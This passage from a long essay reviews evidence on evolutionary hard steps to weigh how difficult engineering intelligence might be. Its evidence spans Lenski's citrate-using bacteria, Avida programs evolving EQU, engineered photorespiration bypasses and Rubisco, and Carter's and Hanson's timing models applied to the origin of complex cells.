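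They obtained 46 independent citrate users, the fastest within about 12 generations. In flasks with the same citrate concentration as Lenski's, his original strain evolved citrate use in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, and a different laboratory strain, K-12, did so in 15 of 16. When the team deleted *citT*, no citrate users appeared, and when they deleted *dctA*, only one did, after 134 days. The four mutants whose genomes they sequenced had the same kind of changes as those in Lenski's flask.

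Counting in generations slightly exaggerates the contrast, because these bacteria spent most of their time starving and took two to three weeks to go through 12 generations. Lenski's population still took much longer, about 15 years.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues offered several reasons for the difference. With daily transfers, a weak citrate user benefits only briefly, after the glucose runs out and before the next transfer, and extra copies of *citT* are a burden for the rest of the day. Lenski's strain also has a defect that keeps *dctA* off, so it needs a mutation that K-12 doesn't. They concluded that the trait was rare because of the experimental conditions.

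One of their arguments is weaker because the *citT* and *dctA* mutations did not have to occur together. They put the chance that a cell has both at about one in 10<sup>14</sup>, and thought that Lenski had screened close to 10<sup>14</sup> cells. That count is roughly right, since the daily totals imply that the 12 populations had produced about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> cells by then. But weak citrate users arose first and survived until later mutations improved them.

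Blount and Lenski replied in a post on Lenski's blog, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They pointed out that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks when they used the right ancestors and plates containing only citrate. They wrote that they had never set out to produce the trait, and that its rapid appearance under other conditions "in no way undermines the slowness and rarity" of its evolution in their flasks.

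They objected more strongly to the statement that no new genetic information had evolved. By that standard, they wrote, Darwin's *Origin of Species* contained no new information in 1859, since its letters and words already existed. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a report for The Scientist, judged the debate more about semantics than science. Minnich and Hovde (2025) continued it in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, defending their reading of the experiment against a new model of it. Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design.

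The two groups disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. The critics showed that the trait does not require tens of thousands of generations of preparation, since the original strain evolved it in about two months. Those mutants grew only weakly, and the team stopped the experiment without waiting for them to improve. Blount and Lenski showed that preparation did matter in their own experiment. Both can be right, because the feeding schedule determines whether the step depends on earlier mutations. A cell that faces six days of hunger probably gains a net benefit from taking up even a little citrate. With fresh glucose every day, there was no net benefit until the cells had adapted to acetate.

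Other experiments with *E. coli* also show that a population's history affects how it evolves, even when selection is strong. In *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, starving populations repeatedly acquired the same mutations, but many of these were useful only in cells that already had certain others. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a population's past can restrict how far it later diversifies.

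### Programs that evolve arithmetic

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports a computer experiment that tested whether intermediate rewards matter, which Lenski's flask experiment was not designed to test. The researchers used Avida, a software world of small programs that copy themselves, and could record every mutation. About one in 400 instructions is copied wrongly. Each new program overwrites a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copy themselves faster spread.

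A program runs faster if it can perform any of nine logic functions on pairs of 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two numbers have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ. NAND, which outputs 0 when both digits are 1 and otherwise outputs 1, is the only logical operation built into Avida's 26 instructions. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move numbers around in the right order. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

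Performing a function that needs at least n NANDs multiplied a program's energy supply by 2<sup>n</sup>, so the multiplier ranged from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. Every population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could replicate but not perform any of the functions, and evolved for roughly 16,000 generations. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
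|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 percent) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34 percent) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

A larger final reward does little to help a population that gets no reward for the intermediate steps. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million for those rewarded for every function. The 32-fold reward for EQU was available throughout, but no program in these populations ever earned it. Similarly, the bacteria in Lenski's flasks went years without using the citrate there, although it would have been a large source of food.

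The middle row of the table covers 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each environment, so although programs needed some simpler functions to build on, they needed no particular one. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had biased the experiment by studying a function with useful precursors. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such precursors, and that EQU never evolved without them.

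### Harmful steps that helped

The researchers traced one successful lineage in detail. It reached EQU after 111 steps. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 did not change it and 18 lowered it. The mutation just before EQU was one of the most harmful, since it destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that it depended on the mutation.

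Only two programs ever carried the harmful mutation without EQU, which matches the expected number of carriers, 1/δ, when δ is one half. This was stochastic tunnelling. It was lucky but not extremely rare, since in 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), Covert, Lenski, Wilke and Ofria tested how much harmful mutations matter overall, which three cases don't show. They ran Avida populations in which the software blocked every harmful mutation and compared them with ordinary ones. In the long run, the ordinary populations reached significantly higher fitness, because some harmful mutations carried them across fitness valleys they could not have crossed otherwise. The advantage shrank or vanished when the team made mutations much more or much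 less frequent.

### Changing the rewards without designing the product

In these experiments people made a hard step easy by changing what selection rewarded, but mutation determined how the step was made. In Van Hofwegen and colleagues' bacteria, different mutations gave *citT* a promoter. In one lineage a mobile piece of DNA landed in front of the gene, and in another a deletion joined it to a neighbouring gene that is very active in starving cells. The 23 populations of computer programs that evolved EQU produced different programs for it, which used between 17 and 43 instructions.

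Setting rewards still takes some knowledge. The Avida team knew that EQU can be built from NANDs, and they set higher rewards for functions that need more of them. But a rough idea of useful intermediates was enough, since EQU evolved whichever one or two simpler functions they left unrewarded. Van Hofwegen and colleagues needed even less knowledge, because they could make citrate more valuable to a starving cell without knowing the evolutionary route in advance.

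This form of directed design takes less work than that of Yudkowsky's programmer. It is also relevant to the argument about intelligence. If evolution was slow to reach some stage because the earlier stages didn't benefit animals, a person who can recognise those earlier stages can reward them.

An experimenter can also change the environment over time. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* found that Avida populations explored more widely in environments that changed cyclically. These results don't show whether the same methods help train neural networks, because gradient descent does not depend on rare beneficial mutations arising by chance.

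### From flasks and small programs to brains

Some results from Avida carry over to living things. At high mutation rates, programs that replicate slowly but tolerate mutations well can outcompete faster, more fragile ones. Biologists later studied the same effect in viruses that infect bacteria. Numerical results such as waiting times carry over much less well.

One reason is the size of Avida's rewards, which multiply together. A program that performs all nine functions gets 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as much energy for its length as the ancestor. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, a 2011 critique, points out that benefits this large are extremely rare in nature. It reports that average fitness rose 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations, about seven orders of magnitude more than in experiments with real organisms. When benefits were smaller, chance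 mostly determined the fate of mutations that changed fitness by about 20 percent or less.

That threshold is surprisingly high and may be peculiar to Avida, since standard theory predicts one nearer 0.03 percent for a population of 3,600. The critique is a good reason to distrust the speed of evolution in Avida. It does less to weaken the comparison between the two groups, in which 23 populations evolved EQU in one and none did in the other, because EQU earned the same 32-fold reward in both.

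Animals also get far fewer tries than bacteria. With an effective population of 10,000, like that of human ancestors, 75,000 generations would produce 750 million births. One of Lenski's flasks produces that many cells in less than two days. A step that took 15 years to appear among 12 flasks could be too improbable for a lineage of large animals, unless there were many more routes to the same result or much stronger selection at each stage.

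Sexual recombination can separate mutations that help only as a pair. Lenski and colleagues acknowledged that their programs, being asexual, could keep such mutations together. Covert and colleagues later allowed programs to recombine and found that harmful mutations still brought a long-term benefit. This is reassuring, but a program of 50 or 100 instructions is a poor model of a genome with thousands of genes on many chromosomes.

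Perhaps the largest difference between these experiments and the evolution of human thought is how much was already in place. The bacteria that came to use citrate switched on a transporter they already had and processed the citrate with existing enzymes. EQU required more new construction, but it still takes only a few dozen instructions, and Avida can immediately check whether all 32 digits are right. An animal that reasons slightly better gets no such test. It may gain nothing for years, and then only if its surroundings happen to reward the kind of reasoning it is better at. Nobody has a list of simpler functions for human thought comparable to the eight that led to EQU, so an experimenter who wanted to reward the intermediate steps would have to guess what they are.

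## Enzymes and metabolic pathways that evolution did not build

In the experiments with bacteria and small programs, people changed which traits selection favored but relied on mutation to produce them. Biologists can also design genes themselves and put them into living cells. This allows the closest comparison between selection and directed design, because both have to work with proteins inside cells. Designers have given plants metabolic shortcuts that no plant seems to have evolved, but they have had much less success improving the enzyme that makes these shortcuts useful.

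### An enzyme that picks up oxygen

Plants use the enzyme Rubisco to take carbon from the air. Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar, which then splits into two three-carbon molecules that the plant can turn into sugar and starch. Sometimes Rubisco attaches oxygen instead, and the plant gets only one three-carbon molecule, plus a two-carbon molecule that interferes with photosynthesis. *Synthetic biology in plants*, a 2024 review, estimates that about a quarter of Rubisco's reactions use oxygen at 25 °C in C3 plants, the large group that includes wheat, rice and soybeans.

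Photorespiration salvages the two-carbon molecules. The plant converts them to glycolate, moves this through several cell compartments and makes one useful three-carbon molecule from every two. The fourth carbon escapes as carbon dioxide. The process also releases ammonia, which the plant must use energy to recapture. Photorespiration lowers the efficiency of photosynthesis in C3 crops by 20 to 50 percent, according to *Synthetic glycolate metabolism pathways stimulate crop growth and productivity in the field* (South, Cavanagh and colleagues, 2019).

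### A shortcut in tobacco

South and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shorter route for breaking down glycolate. The best of their three designs needed only two added enzymes, one from a green alga and one from pumpkin, both tagged to enter the chloroplast, where Rubisco works. There the glycolate breaks down completely to carbon dioxide, which Rubisco can fix again. In some plants the team also suppressed the gene for a transporter that exports glycolate from the chloroplast, so that more of it would take the new route.

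For the main field trial, in 2017, South and colleagues planted five blocks of seven plots in random order. The middle 16 of each plot's 36 plants were test plants, surrounded by ordinary tobacco so that they all had similar neighbours. The original abstract reported that many lines gained more than 40 percent in biomass. That figure was too high because the analysis had treated individual plants, rather than blocks, as independent replicates. The team corrected the error in August 2019, after Ed Buckler pointed it out. In the corrected analysis, plants with both the shortcut and the suppressed transporter gained 24 percent on average, with a range of 19 to 37 percent. Plants with the shortcut alone gained 10 percent, which was not statistically significant.

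*Shortcutting photorespiration* (Meacham‐Hensold, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reviews later trials of the same design in other crops. Potatoes with the shortcut produced 9.5 percent more tuber mass in a mild season and 30 percent more in a season with two early heatwaves. Rice yields rose by up to 35 percent. Suppressing the transporter did not add to the gains in either crop, and in the mild season potatoes with the transporter suppressed did worse than ordinary ones. Most of the trials used small plots at a single site.

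This success depended less on foresight than one might expect. South and colleagues built 17 versions of their three designs and screened thousands of seedlings under bright light with almost no carbon dioxide. A computer model had predicted that a different design, with five genes from *E. coli*, would do best once the transporter was shut down. In the real plants, shutting down the transporter cancelled that design's gains.

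The winning design appears to use more energy than the natural pathway. Ordinary photorespiration uses 5 molecules of ATP and 3 of NADPH (another energy carrier) for each oxygen that Rubisco picks up. Meacham‐Hensold and colleagues calculate that the shortcut uses about 7.4 of ATP and 3 of NADPH, because it releases four times as much carbon dioxide for Rubisco to fix again. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how it raises yields.

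### Carbon cycles designed backwards

A more ambitious approach is to replace Rubisco's whole cycle of reactions. In *A synthetic pathway for the fixation of carbon dioxide in vitro* (2016), Schwander and colleagues started from the chemistry they wanted, worked backwards to a set of reactions, and looked for enzymes to carry them out. Their CETCH cycle uses 17 enzymes from nine organisms. In a test tube, it fixed 5 nanomoles of carbon dioxide per minute for each milligram of protein. *Topological Analysis of the Carbon-Concentrating CETCH Cycle and a Photorespiratory Bypass* (2021) gives a rate of 1 to 3 for the natural cycle. CETCH also needs about 20 percent less energy, according to *Synthetic anaplerotic modules for the direct synthesis of complex molecules from CO2* (2022).

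Nearly all the enzymes in the CETCH cycle came from nature, but the combination did not exist there. The 2021 analysis counts 16 natural enzymes and one artificial one, while the 2024 review counts three artificial ones. The cycle replaces Rubisco with a kind of enzyme that some bacteria already had. The DOE Joint Genome Institute, which supplied DNA for the project, describes the version in CETCH as nearly 20 times faster than Rubisco.

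Pathways are also easier to run in a test tube than in a living cell. Natural pathways can send carbon wherever the cell needs it, whereas CETCH was designed to produce only glyoxylate, which has few connections to the rest of a plant's metabolism. Ten years later, *Microbial CO2 bioconversion* (2026) still describes getting CETCH to work in living microbes as a challenge, and says that most synthetic pathways have not left the laboratory.

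A few designed cycles run in living cells. The most striking is the McG cycle, which Lu and colleagues (2025) added to the small weed *Arabidopsis* using six foreign enzymes. It works alongside the natural cycle and turns glycolate into a building block for fats without losing carbon. *Endowing plants with a dual-cycle heart to boost CO2 fixation* (Zhao, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports that the plants tripled in weight and seed yield, and that their leaves contained 200 times as much of the main storage fat. Academia Sinica (2025), the Taiwanese institution where Lu's team works, reports a two- to threefold increase in biomass, more than the team expected. It also lists several open problems, including whether the change stays stable over generations.

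*Design and implementation of aerobic and ambient CO2-reduction* (2025) demonstrates another new cycle, CORE, in living cells. In a model, combining it with photosynthesis makes photorespiration absorb carbon dioxide instead of releasing it, and reduces ATP use by 27 percent. But a cycle that works in a test tube can fail in a plant. *In vitro demonstration and in planta characterization of a condensed, reverse TCA* (2025) describes a cycle that fixed carbon in a test tube. When its designers put the genes into the oilseed plant *Camelina*, they could not detect one of the key enzymes, although its gene was active. The plants still changed, probably because the remaining enzymes were doing something other than running the cycle.

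### Enzymes from a computer

All these pathways rely mainly on enzymes that evolution had already produced. Designers can now also make enzymes for reactions that no known natural enzyme catalyzes. An enzyme's catalytic rate, k<sub>cat</sub>, is the number of reactions one molecule of it completes per second when it has all the raw material it can use. Its efficiency, k<sub>cat</sub>/K<sub>M</sub>, measures how well it works when raw material is scarce. *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (Bar-Even et al., 2011) found that a typical natural enzyme has a rate of about 10 per second and an efficiency of about 100,000 per molar per second. The best are thousands of times more efficient.

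Until recently, computer-designed enzymes fell far short of this and needed many rounds of improvement in the laboratory. Listov and colleagues (2025), in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, designed enzymes for a ring-opening reaction that chemists use as a test case. Their best initial design differed from every natural protein by more than 140 mutations and reached a rate of 2.8 per second and an efficiency of 12,700. Changing one amino acid that earlier designers had all treated as essential raised the rate to 30 per second and the efficiency to more than 100,000. Lauko and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed enzymes that cut ester bonds with efficiencies of up to 220,000.

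So designed enzymes can now match an average natural one, at least on fairly easy reactions such as cutting the esters in the second study, which break readily. But their design still relied heavily on evolved proteins. Listov and colleagues assembled their enzymes from fragments of natural backbones, and the software behind the ester-cutting enzymes was trained on thousands of natural protein structures.

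Directed evolution needs less theory. The experimenter picks a target reaction, makes many random variants of an enzyme, keeps the best and repeats. Kan and colleagues (2016), in *Directed evolution of cytochrome c for carbon–silicon bond formation*, started with a bacterial protein that normally carries electrons but could very weakly join carbon to silicon. Three mutations, each an improvement, made it more than 15 times as productive as the best catalysts chemists had made for the reaction. No known organism makes such bonds. Selection had presumably never favoured these mutations because bacteria don't encounter the ingredients, which the chemists supplied.

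### Decades of work on Rubisco

Rubisco suggests that design is not generally better than selection at improving enzymes. It is slow and sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, and an improved version could be worth a great deal to farmers. Yet *A Cyanobacterial Screening Platform for Rubisco Mutant Variants* (2025) calls it an elusive target after several decades of attempts.

Part of the difficulty is a trade-off. Faster Rubiscos tend to be worse at telling carbon dioxide from oxygen, as biologists found when they replaced tobacco's Rubisco with one from a bacterium. According to *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* (2026), the bacterial enzyme's top speed was twice as high but its affinity for carbon dioxide about eight times lower. By the standard formula, and ignoring other complications, an enzyme works at the rate

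v = kC / (C + K),

where k is its top speed, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and K is the concentration at which it reaches half its top speed. Suppose that C is half the tobacco enzyme's K, which is roughly right for a leaf in ordinary air. The bacterial enzyme, with twice the k and eight times the K, then works only about a third as fast as the tobacco one. The leaves also contained only 40 percent as much of it. The plants needed air with 1 percent carbon dioxide, more than 20 times the normal level.

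Directed evolution has done a little better, mostly on Rubiscos that were poor to begin with. *Evolving Methanococcoides burtonii archaeal Rubisco for improved photosynthesis and plant growth* (2016) reports raising the archaeal enzyme's rate from 0.6 per second to between 1.0 and 1.2, compared with 3.4 for tobacco Rubisco. Zhou and Whitney (2019), in *Directed Evolution of an Improved Rubisco*, made a bacterial Rubisco 27 percent faster without losing specificity, but cells assembled 40 percent less of it. Plant Rubisco is even harder to work with because it has 16 subunits and needs several helper proteins to fold and assemble, so a change that speeds up the reaction can disrupt assembly.

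Rubisco may still have room for improvement despite these failures. *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (2025) tested more than 99 percent of the possible single amino acid changes to one bacterial Rubisco and found rare ones that improve its affinity for carbon dioxide. *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* (2026) argues that the trade-off among plants is weaker than biologists had thought, and may largely reflect how slowly the enzyme evolves. Rubisco may therefore be a case of lag. But designers have faced much the same difficulty as selection, because the useful changes are rare and nobody can reliably predict them.

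### Why plants lack the shortcut

Natural selection could reach the tobacco shortcut without crossing a fitness valley if results from engineered tobacco and potatoes also apply to wild plants. The shortcut would have to come before the suppressed transporter, because plants with only the suppression grow poorly in ordinary air and selection would remove them. In the greenhouse, the shortcut helped tobacco without the suppression, and adding the suppression increased the benefit. Part of the shortcut may also be useful on its own. Meacham‐Hensold and colleagues cite potatoes that had only the first enzyme of the *E. coli* pathway and more than doubled their tuber yield.

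A more likely obstacle is access to the necessary genes. Tobacco cannot breed with an alga, and genes rarely pass between such distant species by accident, which would make the shortcut a chance-event hard step. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar shortcut in rice uses only rice's own enzymes, redirected to the chloroplast. One of them produces toxic hydrogen peroxide, so moving it first could harm the plant. Starting with the enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide would probably be harmless, which makes this more of a fitness plateau than a fitness valley.

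Evolutionary lag is a less convincing explanation here than for Rubisco, because plants have had time to deal with photorespiration and many did so by another method. Maize, sugarcane and other C4 plants concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco so that it seldom reacts with oxygen. This mechanism has evolved more than 60 times.

Another possibility is that the shortcut doesn't benefit wild plants. Photorespiration also helps plants take up nitrate and supplies the amino acid serine. In one study of tobacco, 27 to 39 percent of the carbon in the pathway left it as serine. A wild plant short of nitrogen or water may gain little from extra sugar. *Climate change challenges, plant science solutions* (2022) reports that in rice, the shortcut built from the plant's own enzymes raised photosynthesis by 22 percent but increased yields only in some seasons. The plants also set fewer seeds.

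South and colleagues weighed leaves and stems in the field, but seeds matter more for selection. In their greenhouse, only one line with the shortcut and the suppressed transporter produced significantly more seed. The McG plants did triple their seed yield, but they grew in a laboratory without drought, insects or competitors. The missing shortcut is therefore weak evidence that selection could not take this step. Some of the designers' advantage comes from farming, which supplies the water and fertiliser that let a plant use the extra carbon.

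### Escaping evolution's limits, and backfiring

The philosophers Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, reject the idea that natural selection is a master engineer whose work people can only spoil. They were writing about changes to human genes, but much of their argument applies to plants. Selection is slow to spread a useful mutation, which in plants and animals almost always stays within one lineage, whereas a genetic engineer can move it to another lineage directly. The tobacco shortcut supports this point, since it combines enzymes from an alga and a pumpkin. Selection also does nothing for traits that don't affect reproduction, however much people value them. Leaf weight is a fair example.

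Bostrom and Sandberg, however, warn that interventions in evolved systems we barely understand "often fail or backfire". In plant engineering, for example, researchers tried to get more out of wheat's Rubisco by removing a substance that blocks the enzyme in the dark. According to Patil, Muthan and Sanjaya's *Not just Rubisco* (2026), the plants ended up with less Rubisco and less grain, because the substance had also been protecting the enzyme from being broken down. An early attempt to reroute photorespiration in tobacco killed patches of leaf, and one of South and colleagues' three designs left about a quarter of its lines stunted and yellow.

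These failures are a strong argument against trusting untested designs, but a weaker one against design as a method of search, because an engineer can discard a stunted seedling and try another version. Powell and Buchanan's case is limited more by how little the successful projects changed. Bostrom and Sandberg remark that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is far easier than building a car. South and colleagues added two enzymes and turned down one gene in a plant that already had tens of thousands of genes and working photosynthesis.

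## Rare accidents and complex designs in the history of life

Every plant in those trials already had complex cells and chloroplasts, which took evolution more than two billion years to produce. Such long delays suggest that human intelligence may have depended on hard steps, meaning steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. For AI, the kind of hard step matters as much as the number of steps, because engineers can skip a rare accident more easily than a complex design.

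### Carter's timing argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He found this odd because the Sun's life depends on its supply of hydrogen, which has no direct bearing on how fast animals evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, describe the three explanations he considered. Intelligence might typically evolve much faster than stars age, but then humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. The two times might be about the same, which Carter thought implausible. Or intelligence might typically take far longer to evolve than a star lasts, in which case most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would probably do so late. Carter preferred the last explanation and suggested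 that only one or two steps had been hard, such as the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates a hard step with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. Suppose that a hard step happens at an average rate λ, so low that the typical wait, 1/λ, is much longer than the habitable period L. The chance that it happens within a time t is then about λt. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is about

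P(t) = λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> t<sup>n</sup> / n!

With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 32 times as likely to complete them. Among planets that complete all n hard steps within a habitable period of length L, the fraction that have finished by time t is (t/L)<sup>n</sup>, so only 3 percent finish five hard steps in the first half of the period. On average, these planets have L/(n + 1) of habitable time left after the last step.

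The time left on Earth therefore gives a rough estimate of n. Climate models now suggest that the brightening Sun will end complex life in about a billion years, long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. If Earth has used 4.5 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window, the best fit is four or five hard steps. In a later paper, Carter favours five, or six if life began on Mars. His six candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, large animals and human civilisation.

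Carter's reasoning relies on the observation selection effect, since only planets where life succeeded have anyone on them to ask the question. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports an objection by Whitmire, who argues that Earth before life was a representative Earth-like planet, so life's later appearance there is evidence that life starts easily. That would be right if someone had picked Earth in advance, but nobody did, and even then Earth would be only one case.

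### Five locks in one hour

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson explains the timing with the example of a person who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial, so each takes ten times as long as the one before. The table compares the usual time for each lock with its average time in the rare hours when all five open.

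| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | | 0.24 hours |

By a rough calculation, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the five-dial lock takes no longer than the four-dial lock, although it is ten times as hard. When the available time is much shorter than a hard step's usual wait, the step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in that time. Making the step ten times harder therefore makes success ten times rarer, but hardly changes when the step happens in the histories that succeed.

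Fossil dates therefore can't show how hard a hard step was. They also can't show why, because the rate λ could describe a chance meeting of two cells, the crossing of a fitness valley or a rare combination of many changes. The dates do limit how many hard steps could have occurred in sequence. If intelligence had needed a thousand, planets where it evolved would have an average of L/1,001, or about 5 million years, left. Earth seems to have about 1 billion.

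Hanson's model also predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history. Mills and colleagues find that the intervals between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three. This fits the prediction but supports it only weakly, because Hanson's figures allow each interval to vary by three-quarters of its average or more, so quite uneven dates would fit as well. Some researchers have also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates, which makes the test partly circular.

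### Chance and complexity

A chance-event hard step depends on a rare event, though its product may be simple to specify or copy. The pair of mutations that took 10 billion generations to cross a fitness valley is an example, since about 42 bits were enough to identify it. A complexity hard step produces something with many parts adjusted to one another, so any search process, including directed design, must find a lot of information.

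The genetic code shows how hard it can be to tell a rare accident from a complex design. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". The table contains at most 64 × log<sub>2</sub> 21, or about 281 bits. But cells also need machinery to apply it, including enzymes that are each hundreds of amino acids long. The genes for those enzymes are written in the same code.

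Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that this mutual dependence made the step hard. The code (C) specifies the machinery that interprets it (I), so I = f(C), and an organism built by the machinery preserves the code, so C = g(I). Evolution had to reach a stable pair that satisfies both equations. In their view, human language was the other such bottleneck, and the two together may explain why technological societies are rare.

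This is a conjecture, and mutual dependence need not be a problem for a designer. Programmers face the same circular dependence when they write a compiler (a program that translates source code for a computer) in the language it translates. They write a small first version in another language and use it to build the rest. Engineers can therefore get around the circular dependence fairly easily, but they still have to design the parts.

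*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, describes a worse possibility for engineers, in which intelligence consists of an easy module that natural selection can improve and a hard module that contains most of the complexity and appeared by sheer luck. Luck can supply only a limited amount of complexity, however, because each extra bit halves the chance of success. Hanson counts about 10<sup>21</sup> stars in the visible universe. If each had a planet on which 10<sup>20</sup> animals were born, that would be 10<sup>41</sup> tries, enough to find about 136 bits by chance, the size of 17 characters of plain text.

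A module of much more than 136 bits would be unlikely to arise by luck anywhere, unless the universe is far bigger than the part we can see. A complex brain design probably evolved through many stages that each helped the animal, with luck supplying only a small part. That is mildly encouraging for engineers, because it means a path of useful intermediates existed. But no computer could find even 136 bits by blind search, and a long path takes time to follow.

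### How the complex cell began

Bacteria and archaea have small cells with little internal structure. Animals, plants and fungi have eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus and contain mitochondria, compartments that use oxygen to release energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell, probably an archaeon. The oldest clear evidence of eukaryotes dates from 1.6 to 1.9 billion years ago, about two billion years after life began. All living eukaryotes share one ancestor, so their origin appears to be an evolutionary singularity, an innovation known to have arisen only once.

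The improbable step may have been the merger itself. Many eukaryotes can swallow other cells, but Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, point out that this takes complex machinery found only in eukaryotes. Without it, a bacterium might get inside another cell only by a rare accident. One kind of bacterium does live inside another in the tissues of some mealybugs, although the outer one depends on the insect. If entry was the obstacle, the merger was a chance-event hard step, and a laboratory that could inject one cell into another could skip it.

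The merger may also have been easier than what followed. Bacteria that burst inside the host could have released DNA that spread introns, stretches that interrupt genes, through the host's genome. Modern eukaryotes cut introns out with a large molecular machine, the spliceosome, and the nucleus keeps unedited gene copies away from the machinery that makes proteins. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that the first hybrid cells had neither defence and could make few working proteins. A tiny population would have had to evolve both defences before harmful mutations drove it to extinction. That would be much closer to a complexity hard step, and injecting a bacterium into a host would not accomplish it.

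Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, notes growing evidence that several bacterial partners contributed to the eukaryotic cell. This would make sense if the crucial invention was the ability to swallow other cells, because a cell that regularly eats bacteria has many chances to keep one as a partner. Evolving the machinery for swallowing would then be the hard step, and the mergers would follow from it. Watson adds that biologists do not agree on how eukaryotes began.

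A small amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, provides a partial check. Its ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that this kind of merger happened only once, more than a billion years ago, when a eukaryote took in a different photosynthetic bacterium whose descendants became the chloroplasts of plants and most algae. Some genes from the amoeba's bacterium have since moved to the amoeba's nucleus, and the amoeba sends the resulting proteins back to the bacterium's descendants. Many biologists treat this protein transport as a hallmark of a true organelle, so *Paulinella* seems to have repeated much of the later adjustment between host and bacterium as well as the merger.

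A second origin is strong evidence against a very long wait. If such a merger takes β years on average, the chance of at least one more in the next τ years is 1 − e<sup>−τ/β</sup>. Over a billion years, the chance is 63 percent if β is a billion years, but only 0.1 percent if β is a trillion. The second origin in *Paulinella* is therefore more than 600 times as likely under the shorter wait.

However, the amoeba was already a eukaryote, with a nucleus, spliceosomes and a way of swallowing bacteria. Its history suggests that a complex cell can take in a partner and adapt to it without extraordinary luck, but it is weak evidence about how the first complex cell got its mitochondria or survived the introns. If the origin of eukaryotes was a hard step, the difficulty probably lay in one of those events or in evolving the swallowing machinery, rather than in mergers generally.

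### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. They first question whether the supposed singularities were unique. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that old innovations can look unique because other lineages that had them died out without trace. He found that supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, a period with a poor fossil record. He also looked at small groups that had fairly recently evolved some repeated innovation, such as a tooth that certain sea snails use to attack prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 percent had five or fewer species, so they could easily have vanished.

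*Paulinella* fits this pattern, with three known photosynthetic species compared with more than 500,000 land plants that descend from the older merger. If those three had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would recognise their fossils as a separate origin of photosynthesis in eukaryotes. Some puzzling early fossils taken for eukaryotes might likewise come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea, but nobody has identified such a fossil. Lineages that left no trace cannot count as evidence that a step was easy.

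Even an innovation that evolves easily can remain unique if the first success prevents later ones. Once cyanobacteria had become efficient at making oxygen from water and sunlight, they may have outcompeted any organisms that were still evolving the same ability. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and by adding oxygen it destroyed the conditions for a second origin. Humans may have done something similar if they drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

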